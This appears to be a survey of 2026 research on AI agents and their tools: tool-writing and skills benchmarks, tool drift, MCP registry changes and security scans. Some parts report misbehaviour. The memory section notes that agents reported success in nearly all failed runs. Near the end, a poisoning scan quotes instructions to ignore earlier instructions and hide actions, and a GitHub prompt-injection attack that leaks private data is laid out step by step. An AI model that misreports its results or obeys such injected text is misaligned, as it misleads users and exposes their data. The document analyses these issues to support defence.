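### Agents that write their own tools

If no suitable tool exists, an agent that can run code may write one. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability using 86 existing MCP servers that contain 508 tools. Each model received a description of what was needed and had to write the tool definitions and the program that implements them. The researchers checked whether the resulting server started, whether its definitions resembled the originals and whether its tools returned the expected results. A separate model, Qwen3-14B, then tried to use the new tools on the benchmark's 2,150 tasks.

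The models wrote each server either in a single attempt or in a loop of up to ten steps in which they could run and repair the code. The table shows how often the servers started and how useful they were for the tasks (higher is better).

| Model | Started, single attempt | Started, with repair | Task score, single attempt | Task score, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 94.1% | 0.372 | 0.604 |
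| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 97.7% | 0.103 | 0.581 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1.2% | 96.4% | 0.012 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 69.4% | 0.012 | 0.332 |

Most of the servers that Gemini and Claude wrote in a single attempt did not start. Running the code let the models fix this, but it helped less with tools that ran but did the wrong thing. On tests that included invalid and borderline inputs, even the best model with repair scored only 0.255 out of 1. A tool that starts and has a plausible definition may therefore still behave wrongly, and an agent that writes a tool during a task has no outside reviewer to catch this.

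Xia and colleagues say their task score, which they call a success rate, compares the new tools with the originals, but the formula they print gives zero whenever Qwen3-14B does a task perfectly with the original tools, however good the new ones are. It is therefore safer to use the scores to compare single attempts against repair than to read them as shares of tasks completed. The tools were also relatively easy to write, because the researchers excluded servers that need a login or extensive access to the computer.

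### Agents given skills

Skills, the folders of instructions described earlier, give an agent knowledge of how to do a task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how skills affected agents' performance on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on each task, three times without skills and three times with skills that experts had chosen for that task. Automatic tests checked whether the agent had succeeded.

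The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands agent reached the highest rate, 67.3%, up from 51.5%. The gain also depended on the agent software. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. On one task, detecting an intrusion in a computer network, success rose from zero to 81.5%. A safety test of an agent without skills can therefore miss an ability that the agent gains when someone installs the right skill folder.

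These averages probably overstate the benefit of a typical skill. When Li and colleagues built the benchmark, they rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also counted about two million published skills but supplied agents only with ones that suited the task. Agents usually opened these skills, unlike in the early experiments that Arcade described, but finding the right one in a large library is harder. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents must choose from an installed library, but does not yet report results. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a study of methods for improving skills, warns that scores from different versions of SkillsBench are not directly comparable because the tasks have changed.

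More instructions did not always help. Scores rose by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and 19.0 on tasks with two or three, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. The longest and most exhaustive skills raised scores by just 0.7 points. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the tasks with many or long skills may simply have been harder.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that the skill had prescribed an overly complex method, replaced a better method the agent would have used without it, or led the agent to use software it could not debug. They propose that each skill state when it applies and include a simpler fallback method.

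Three of the agents also wrote their own skills before starting work, and all three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, and sometimes writing it took effort away from the task. Other times the agent followed its own instructions, which were wrong but stated with confidence. The agents in Tool-Genesis could run their tools and see them fail, but a wrong written instruction produces no error message.

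## Experiments that change tools an agent already uses

Developers often change a tool after agents have started using it. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to MCP servers, then tested how well agents complete the same tasks with changed tools.

For the first part, Liu and colleagues traced 515 servers on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, through a total of 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn 22.1%. Servers tended to gain tools and arguments, and their descriptions grew longer. The most common changes were rewording a tool's description and adding a tool. They had downloaded 1,461 servers but kept only those they could still run, so the figures may not hold for abandoned servers.

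Liu and colleagues also checked 1,869 servers hosted on Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute the decline to incompatible updates, but most of the failures were general errors such as "Bad Request", which an unmaintained server could also return.

### How the benchmark works

Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the researchers made new versions instead. They took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code in five rounds, making one of eleven kinds of change in each. Some kinds affect a whole tool, some its arguments and some only its descriptions. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote tests that the changed tools had to pass.

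DeepSeek-Chat also wrote the 201 tasks, which combine tools from several servers. The average task puts about 26 tools in the context and takes four or five calls. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and with the servers after three and five rounds of changes. DeepSeek-Chat then graded each attempt from 1 to 10 on task fulfilment, meaning how much of the request the agent completed.

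One task asks the agent to find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel list. The original `get-tickets` tool accepts a station's name or its code. The agent called it directly, received all the trains between the two cities and got full marks. The changed definition adds optional minimum and maximum prices, along with an accurate and seemingly helpful note that a second tool can look up station codes. With this definition, the agent looked up the codes first and searched only for trains between one station in each city, and its score fell to 5.

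In a similar task, GPT-5.4 set the new minimum and maximum price arguments to zero, so the tool found no trains and the score fell from 10 to 4. Both arguments were optional, so the call that had worked before would still have worked.

### Results

The table shows average task fulfilment for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds | Relative change |
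|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The declines are relative, so GPT-5.4's 13.7% decline is a loss of 0.99 points on the ten-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 declined least among the strong models. Llama's score barely changed, but it had failed most of each task from the start.

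In the three strongest models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%. Planning errors include skipping a necessary step, and reasoning errors include misreading a tool's result. Invalid calls and choices of the wrong tool did not increase significantly. The models could still write correct calls to the changed tools, but they were worse at combining them.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of change contributed:

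| Level | Change | Effect on task fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Tool | Add a tool and reword related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Tool | Replace a tool | +0.10 |
| Tool | Remove a tool and move its function to another | −0.13 |
| Argument | Add optional arguments | Negative |
| Argument | Change types, limits or which arguments are required | Negative |
| Argument | Remove arguments | +0.08 |
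| Argument | Add or remove arguments and update the description | Negative |
| Description | Reword the tool's description | −0.81 |
| Description | Reword the arguments' descriptions | Negative |
| Description | Reword both | Negative |

Adding tools and rewording their descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing redundant tools or arguments had little effect. These estimates are rough because, when a server had undergone several changes, the researchers divided the change in score evenly among them.

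They also gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of help with the most heavily changed tools. It scored 6.24 without help, 6.52 when it planned ahead, 6.60 when it reflected on its mistakes, and 6.71 when it had a memory of past work, which made up for nearly half of the loss. The researchers did not test this help with the original tools, where it might have raised scores just as much.

### What the decline measures

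The agents in this experiment started each task with no memory of the old tools, so they had no habits to unlearn and could not notice the change. The decline shows that the changed tools were harder to use for these tasks, perhaps just because there were more of them and their definitions were longer.

The choice of tasks also favours the original tools. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks for those tools, and Liu and colleagues discarded any that the tools seemed unlikely to solve. The same problem affects their check on real updates, which compared current and older versions of real servers on 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that real updates cause the same difficulties, but the agents did better with the newer tools. The older tools may have been worse, or agents may do worse with any version other than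 the one the tasks were written for.

The artificial changes may also be larger than ordinary updates, because Claude's instructions were to make them as extensive as the server's purpose allowed. By one measure, the code edits resembled real updates about as closely as real updates resemble each other, but similar edits can affect an agent very differently.

Using a model as the grader is a smaller concern. Three human experts ranked the attempts from the three stages, and their rankings correlated fairly well with DeepSeek-Chat's (0.73 to 0.85).

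### Other tests of added and removed tools

In a test on a small model, adding a tool also lowered accuracy more than changing the existing tool's description or arguments. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 requests with one tool each. Outdated or promotional text in the description lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renamed or reordered arguments lowered it by 0.7 points. Adding a second tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7 points.

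Chattopadhyay and colleagues then had software check each call against the current definitions and return any errors to the model for correction. On 200 other requests with heavier changes, this raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, repeating the request raised accuracy by only two points. About a quarter of the corrections fixed mistakes that the model had also made with the unchanged tools. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points from the same changes, so stronger models may need such repairs less. The researchers warn that the repairs could also hide the effects of a malicious tool.

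Removing a tool can do much more harm when the agent has to find another way to do the job than when another tool takes over its function, as in MCPEvol-Bench. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generated 200 versions of an online shop's tools. GPT-5 completed 56% of the steps in its tasks with the starting version and 45% after removals. Its average number of calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6 after removals because it kept retrying tools that were gone. Four of the five models did worse after removals than at the start. GPT-5 did better after additions (65%) and after the shop gained shortcuts (77%). Each version of the shop had its own tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

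### Agents that remember the old version

Agents increasingly keep a record of how they did earlier tasks. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when such a record is out of date. In one test, an agent schedules an event and lists the participants in an argument called `attendees`. The calendar service then renames the argument to `guests`. The model's next request includes the new definition, but the model often still writes `attendees`. The service ignores the unknown argument and reports that it accepted the call. The agent then tells the user that the event is scheduled, although the stored event has no participants.

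The researchers compared agents that had done a similar task on the current version, agents that had done one on the old version, and agents with no experience. The table shows the average success rates of six models.

| Where the agent could find the current rule | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
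| Only the documentation lists it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Only the documentation explains a number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Nowhere, because the documentation is incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The meaning of a number changes if, for example, priority 1 used to be the highest and is now the lowest. Interfaces to the task manager Todoist already differ on whether 1 is the highest or lowest priority.

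Agents with current or outdated experience searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, the agent reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed because of outdated experience. The models that Lv and colleagues fine-tuned also fell back on old tools, but they had learned the habit over hundreds of training steps. In this experiment, one earlier call was enough to cause the problem, and more calls made it worse, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

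Outdated experience also lowered success when agents kept it in memory files, retrieved notes or skills, by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 53 when the earlier task was still in the conversation. In the shop experiment by Li and colleagues, records from earlier versions reduced most models' tool calls but did not help them complete more tasks.

Telling the agent about the update with a version number and a notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation first raised it to 99% when placed next to the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt. Even next to the request, the instruction barely helped if the documentation was incomplete. The most dependable remedy was to have the agent read back what the service had stored and correct any mistakes. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to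 69% with incomplete documentation. However, it took more than twice as many model calls as a task done with up-to-date experience. Qwen3.8-Flash read back its changes without being asked and nearly always recovered.

Xu and colleagues built small artificial services that accept outdated calls. They did not test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or services that reject unknown arguments. Such services would expose a renamed field, but not a change in what a number means.

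In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, again with unannounced changes. The agents worked through 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications and could save what they learned. Most changes affected rules, permissions or where data was stored, but some affected which tools could complete an operation. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Average over all tasks | First task after a change | Needed updates saved after that task |
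|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |

Saved experience was still valuable overall, since the same three models averaged only 22 to 26 without it. Agents recovered over the next few tasks, but more slowly when the change affected their tools. By the fourth task, the average benefit of experience was almost back to its earlier level after a change in where data was stored, but still 8.7 points lower after a change in which tools worked.

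### Errors that agents notice and errors they miss

*SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial programming interfaces, found that how often a real service accepts an outdated call depends on how the service publishes its rules. In the figures Xu and colleagues quote from the study, breaking a rule stated only in prose produced no error for 44 of the 61 rules, while breaking any of the 111 rules that software could check always produced one. Four of five services also ignored an argument they did not recognise.

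Agents notice a tool fault much more often when the tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into multi-step tasks from BFCL and ran six models on them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.2% of cases when the tool rejected a renamed argument with an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they spotted the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

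When an argument was renamed and the agent received an error message, it reached the same final state as in a run without faults 59.2% of the time. Two runs without faults ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, so the renaming did not clearly stop agents from finishing. When a tool was missing, agents reached the same state only 39.9% of the time. Models that reason before answering changed course after a fault more often than their ordinary counterparts, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

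Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but this did not help them notice more faults. The instruction that worked for Xu and colleagues was more specific. It made the agent call a second tool and compare the stored data with the request.

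## Surveys of published tools: what they let agents do and how often they change

The experiments so far used tools that researchers had selected, built or altered. Surveys of public catalogues show which tools developers publish and how often they revise them. Microsoft started the servers it found for its survey, but larger surveys rely mostly on developers' descriptions of their servers.

Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of the servers came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest from the Smithery catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the introductory page of each candidate project, discarded projects that were not MCP servers, and listed the tools of the others. Stein did not run the servers, so any tool that a developer left off the introductory page is missing from the data.

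### Perception, reasoning and action tools

Claude then sorted the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, such as concert ticket listings. Reasoning tools process information, as a calculator or a route planner does. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending cryptocurrency or steering a drone. `create_event` is an action tool, while a tool that lists the week's events is a perception tool. The categories describe what a tool lets an agent do, so a command shell counts as an action tool even if an agent only reads files with it.

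Of the published tools, 50.6% are for perception, 36.0% for action and 13.4% for reasoning. People with graduate degrees in machine learning also sorted a sample of the tools, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time. Their labels matched only 72% of the time on whether a server is general-purpose or narrow, so the figures on general-purpose tools are less certain.

Direct impact is one of five attributes that, in Stein's account, determine how far tools widen the action space:

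| Attribute | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | The tool reads or analyses data | The tool changes something |
| Generality | It works with one fixed service | It opens a browser, computer or shell |
| Task and stakes | It submits feedback | It trades cryptocurrency |
| Geography | People use it in one country | People use it worldwide |
| Authorship | Programmers write it alone | AI agents help to write it |

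Where a tool is used and who wrote it do not affect what a single agent can do. Geography still matters because many agents run on the same few models, so a faulty model update could lead trading agents in many countries to make the same bad trades at once. Authorship matters because the supply of new tools no longer depends on programmers' time if agents can write them.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US government survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. An occupation's rating is only a rough guide to a tool's risk, because the tool may do only a minor part of the job. For example, the medical tools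 in the collection process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

### How downloads stand in for use

No public record shows how often agents call each tool, so Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on npm and on PyPI, its counterpart for Python packages. Stein could do this for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The method counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If 1,000 people download a calendar server with nine tools that read events and one that creates them, the method records 1,000 uses of each tool, even if no agent ever creates an event.

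The counts also leave out cached copies, companies' private copies and remote servers, which users don't need to download. Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect tools developers are trying out rather than ones they use routinely. Software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads but only about 80% of uses recorded by Smithery, which suggests that the download data overrepresent programmers.

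Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of the npm downloads, and another 13 account for 42.9% of the PyPI downloads. If Claude miscategorized one of these servers, the error could noticeably change the overall trend.

### Trends from late 2024 to early 2026

| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
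| Action tools from registered companies, share of downloads | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. An online summary of the study by Stein gives the starting share of action tools as 24%, not 27%, a small difference compared with the rise.

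The rise in action tools came mainly from general-purpose servers, which control a browser or a whole computer. Of their downloads, 94% involved tools that can act. These servers remained at about 21% of all published servers, so their growing share of downloads reflects what people chose to install. Because a few servers dominate downloads, a handful of popular browser tools could account for much of this change.

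Stein's dating of the tools adds some uncertainty. The study dated every tool to its server's creation, using a single copy of each server's introductory page, taken on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. A server created in January 2025 that added its first action tool in August therefore counts as having had it in January. If servers tended to add action tools as they grew, the true rise was steeper than the reported one.

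The figure for AI assistance is based on traces in a project's files and history, such as a coding agent's name in the list of authors or a settings file for Claude Code. A project counts as AI-assisted if it has at least one trace from its first month, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the code an AI wrote. The method also misses code that a developer copied from a chat window. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified some of the introductory pages as AI-written, and the method found traces in only 28% of those projects. The true share of AI-assisted servers is therefore probably higher than 62%. However, some of the increase may only reflect the spread of coding agents that add their names to their work automatically.

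These figures cover only public tools. They exclude, for example, a bank's internal payment tools and the connectors that a company builds into its own chat product. Stein regards the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

### The UK trial with payment tools

The UK AI Security Institute tried this kind of monitoring with the Bank of England. They wanted early signs of agents making payments, especially in cryptocurrencies, where transactions are hard to reverse and less regulated.

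Claude graded each server's ability to handle payments from 0 to 4. A server with no payment function gets 0, and one that only displays invoices or past payments gets 1. A server that creates a payment link for a person to use gets 2. One that pays through a company such as Stripe or PayPal gets 3, and one that pays directly, as a cryptocurrency wallet does, gets 4. People who graded a sample agreed with Claude 83% of the time.

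The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In the text, Stein says these servers can execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools, which might include some that only display information.

Regulators can get several months' notice of official tools by tracking unofficial ones published online. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, while Anthropic added its own connection to the calendar in April 2025 and OpenAI in August. A tool for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet was on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version. Stein recommends scanning public tools for early signs of change. Regulators could then decide which firms to interview and which usage data to request.

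Payment tools can grow in number without banks using them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. Firms considered such systems too unpredictable. The committee nevertheless expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The record does not mention the tool monitor, so it is unclear whether the trial influenced this request.

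By June, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, was arguing that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. She also thought it unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes.

The monitor cannot identify payments that agents make with general-purpose tools, such as a browser logged in to a bank. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as such tools spread, and useless if agents write their own tools whenever they need them. Stein suggests tracking published skills as one remedy, because a skill's instructions show what its author wants a general-purpose tool to do.

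### How often registry entries change

Stein's data include only one copy of each page, so they cannot show how a server changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used the official MCP registry to study these changes. The registry keeps a record of every version a developer publishes, and in August 2026 it held 72,606 records for 21,643 servers. Each record describes the server and usually lists the packages to install or the web address (endpoint) of a remote server.

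Kraishan compared successive records of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version:

| Change between versions | Share of these servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or endpoints | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Description reworded | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Endpoint added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 4.2% |

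Kraishan calls a change silent if the names that identify the server and its packages stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Every edit to a description counts, from fixing a typo to giving the server a new purpose. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had at least one such edit, so the 40.6% consists largely of servers whose developers edited a description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. Such edits are usually harmless.

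The 370 servers whose endpoint moved to another host deserve more attention from security reviewers. If a user installed one of these servers before the move, the same name now leads to a different host, and the protocol gives no notice of the change. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, such as a change of hosting company, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

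Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Developers often correct a server's entry within hours of publishing it, so a review done on the day of publication may be out of date the same day.

The 51.1% figure excludes servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found a similar share by reconstructing 120 observations of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, during which it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Of the servers present for at least ten of the intervals between observations, 75.2% never changed any part of their record. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes.

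This concentration makes it easy to overestimate how quickly a review goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.465% of records changed. If each change were equally likely to affect any server, the share that had changed after n days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)ⁿ

which gives 35.8% after 30 days. Bharti measured only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. For descriptions alone, the share was 3.3%.

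Servers change most often when they are new. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti followed for their first ten weeks after arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. This is a problem for reviewers who save work by rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past. When Bharti simulated this policy, rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. It could not catch new arrivals, which made up about half of all servers with changed descriptions.

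Bharti instead recommends that reviewers store a fingerprint of the text they assessed and repeat the review whenever the text changes. At the registry's size in July, that would mean about 39 reviews a day, plus a regular check of the whole catalogue. Bharti sells this kind of review through a commercial scanner, but the registry data behind the recommendation are public. In the scanner's records, 747 of 18,543 current verdicts referred to descriptions that developers had replaced. About half of these verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner used an old copy of the registry.

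### Why the registry cannot show changes to tools

None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A client gets the definitions from the server with `tools/list`. If the calendar company adds the `attendees` argument and the sentence about invitations, its registry entry can stay the same. On a remote server, the company can make this change without publishing a new version.

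Kraishan's 51.1% and Bharti's 11.9% are therefore not estimates of how often tools change. Any of the 75.2% of servers with a stable record may revise its tools every day, and a server may get a new description without any change to its tools. Kraishan recommends storing each version of the tool definitions in the registry and requiring users to consent again when an endpoint moves to another host.

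In Bharti's data, the descriptions of 861 servers included the number of tools. Developers raised this number 248 times and lowered it 17 times, and one server's count rose from 8 to 27 in a day. These counts are the developers' own claims, but servers also tended to gain tools in the version histories in MCPEvol-Bench.

### Searching published code for poisoned tools

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry, for 31 text patterns associated with eight kinds of security weakness. The scan flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one weakness and 11.1% for a serious one. The most common weakness by far was network exposure without a login, for example a server that accepts connections from any machine.

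Kraishan checked 294 of the flagged cases by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. Of these, 165 were real weaknesses, which gives a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision was 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version, which are easy to recognise from the text, but 0.17 for command injection, where an outsider's input can end up running as a command. A scanner has to trace where a value goes to recognise command injection, and it cannot do that by matching text patterns.

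Kraishan corrected each class by its own precision:

corrected share = observed share × precision

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for exposure without a login, but only 30 of the 42 checked cases were real, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. The estimate for command injection falls from 1.06% to 0.18%, and the corrected figure for all serious weaknesses together is about 7.6%. The pooled precision understates the scanner's precision on the whole registry because it gives rare and common classes equal weight. When each class is weighted by the number of servers flagged for it, about 68% of the flags were probably correct.

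Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan's simplest explanation is that developers with careless habits produce both, so the changes may not have caused the weaknesses. A server's popularity on GitHub barely correlated with its number of findings, so users can't rely on popularity to find a safe server.

The scanner found no suspected tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. It looked for tool descriptions that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide its actions from the user or read a file of passwords before doing anything else. Given no matches in a sample of this size, Kraishan calculates that the true share of servers with such descriptions is unlikely to exceed 0.027%.

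That bound is probably too low. The poisoning patterns apply only to tool definitions, and the scanner could extract definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. For those repositories alone, the upper bound rises to about 0.09%, which is still very low but covers only about a third of the repositories.

Poisoning is also the only class for which Kraishan did not measure precision by hand, because the scanner flagged no cases to check. A separate check of 120 files that the scanner had passed found two weaknesses, neither of them poisoning, but 120 files are far too few to show whether the scanner misses something rare. Kraishan notes that the scanner's patterns would miss disguised instructions. A remote server may also run code that differs from what its developer has published, or send a poisoned definition only to certain users.

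The result is good evidence that crude poisoning of the kind researchers have publicly demonstrated was rare in the registry's published code in August 2026, but we can infer little from it about subtler manipulation. For example, the assertive praise that led GPT-4.1 to call the praised tools in experiments by Faghih and colleagues contains no instruction that these patterns would detect.

### Remote servers after the July revision

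Download counts for the software kits did not show how many servers had moved to the July 2026 version of MCP. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, using 1,000 remote servers drawn at random from the official registry. They contacted each server on 24 October and again on 24 November, each time sending both the new `server/discover` request and the older protocol's handshake. They did not log in or call any tools.

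| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among the servers whose protocol could be determined, the share that answered only the old protocol fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Part of this fall came from servers that stopped responding. The number of unreachable servers rose by 79, and 47 of the failures in November were on a single host, where nearly all the servers had used the old protocol. Among the 540 servers whose protocol was visible on both dates, the share fell less, from 78.1% to 73.1%.

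Of the 422 servers in that group that had answered only the old protocol in October, 27 also answered the new one in November. Sixteen of the 27 shared a domain, so one operator may have made most of the changes. Seventeen of the 27 had rejected the new request in October because it came without a login, and may already have supported the new protocol. Excluding all servers that had rejected the request for lack of a login, 10 of 386 answered the new protocol in November. No server whose protocol was visible on both dates went back to answering only the old protocol.

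Adoption may have been lower still in the first weeks. Wang and colleagues cite a preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, who found the new protocol on 3 of 188 servers about four weeks after the revision. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of growth.

Wang and colleagues advise client developers to keep supporting the old handshake, because a client that uses only the new protocol could not connect to most of these servers. Clients must also expect many tool lists to lack caching fields.

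The registry was growing so fast that any census of it would soon be out of date. Of the 991 servers in the sample with a retrievable history, 581 first appeared after Sunkavalli's test in August. Entries rarely changed address. By the second test, 984 of the 1,000 entries still listed the same endpoint and six listed a different one.

Wang and colleagues also requested live tool lists, which the registry studies did not. The new protocol lets a client state its capabilities in every request, and a server could offer different tools depending on those capabilities. They requested each list twice, first declaring no capabilities and then declaring that the client could ask the user questions. In November, all 108 servers that answered both requests returned the same tool names to both. The comparison covered only names, so it would have missed differences in a tool's description or arguments.

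## Theoretical arguments about what one more tool does to an agent's safety

An agent's safety depends on its combination of tools, but the surveys count each tool separately. For example, a tool that reads contracts and a tool that sends email may each pass a security review, yet an agent with both can send a contract to a stranger.

### Harm that takes more than one tool

Adding a tool to an agent that has n tools creates n new pairs of tools. An agent with 20 tools gains 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three, because the new tool can join any of the 190 existing pairs. A reviewer who examines only the new tool misses all of these combinations.

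Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of the argument. Spera describes an agent by the set of capabilities it starts with and a list of rules, each of which states that certain capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Suppose u₁ is reading contracts, u₂ is sending email and f is leaking a contract, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

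cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither capability leads to a leak by itself, but the two together do. Checking each component separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. In this model, adding a tool can also enlarge the closure, which is the set of things the agent can reach, but can never shrink it.

Extending what an agent can do does not always increase harm, however. Xu and colleagues found, for example, that a tool for reading back stored data lets an agent correct its own mistakes.

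Spera concedes that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step with several prerequisites that must all be met. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a flight after finding a price and checking the visa rules.

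Permission checks on single calls can also miss harmful combinations of calls. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent passes the check at each step because no check tracks where the text came from. They call this "permission laundering".

### The GitHub demonstration

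Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a real combination of this kind. The security company connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with one public code repository and several private ones. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker posts an issue, normally a report of a problem, in the public repository. It contains instructions for an agent.
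2. The account's owner asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetches the issues, which puts the attacker's text into its context.
4. The agent follows the instructions and reads the private repositories.
5. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. The pull request includes what the agent found, so anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time. Invariant Labs set up the repositories itself, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed.

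All the tools came from GitHub, and the attack exploited no bug in the server. It depended on the agent being able to read issues, read private repositories and publish. Reading issues brought the attacker's text to the model, access to the private repositories gave the agent something to leak, and publishing exposed the information to people other than the agent's owner.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who checks each call would have to notice private information in the text of an otherwise ordinary pull request.

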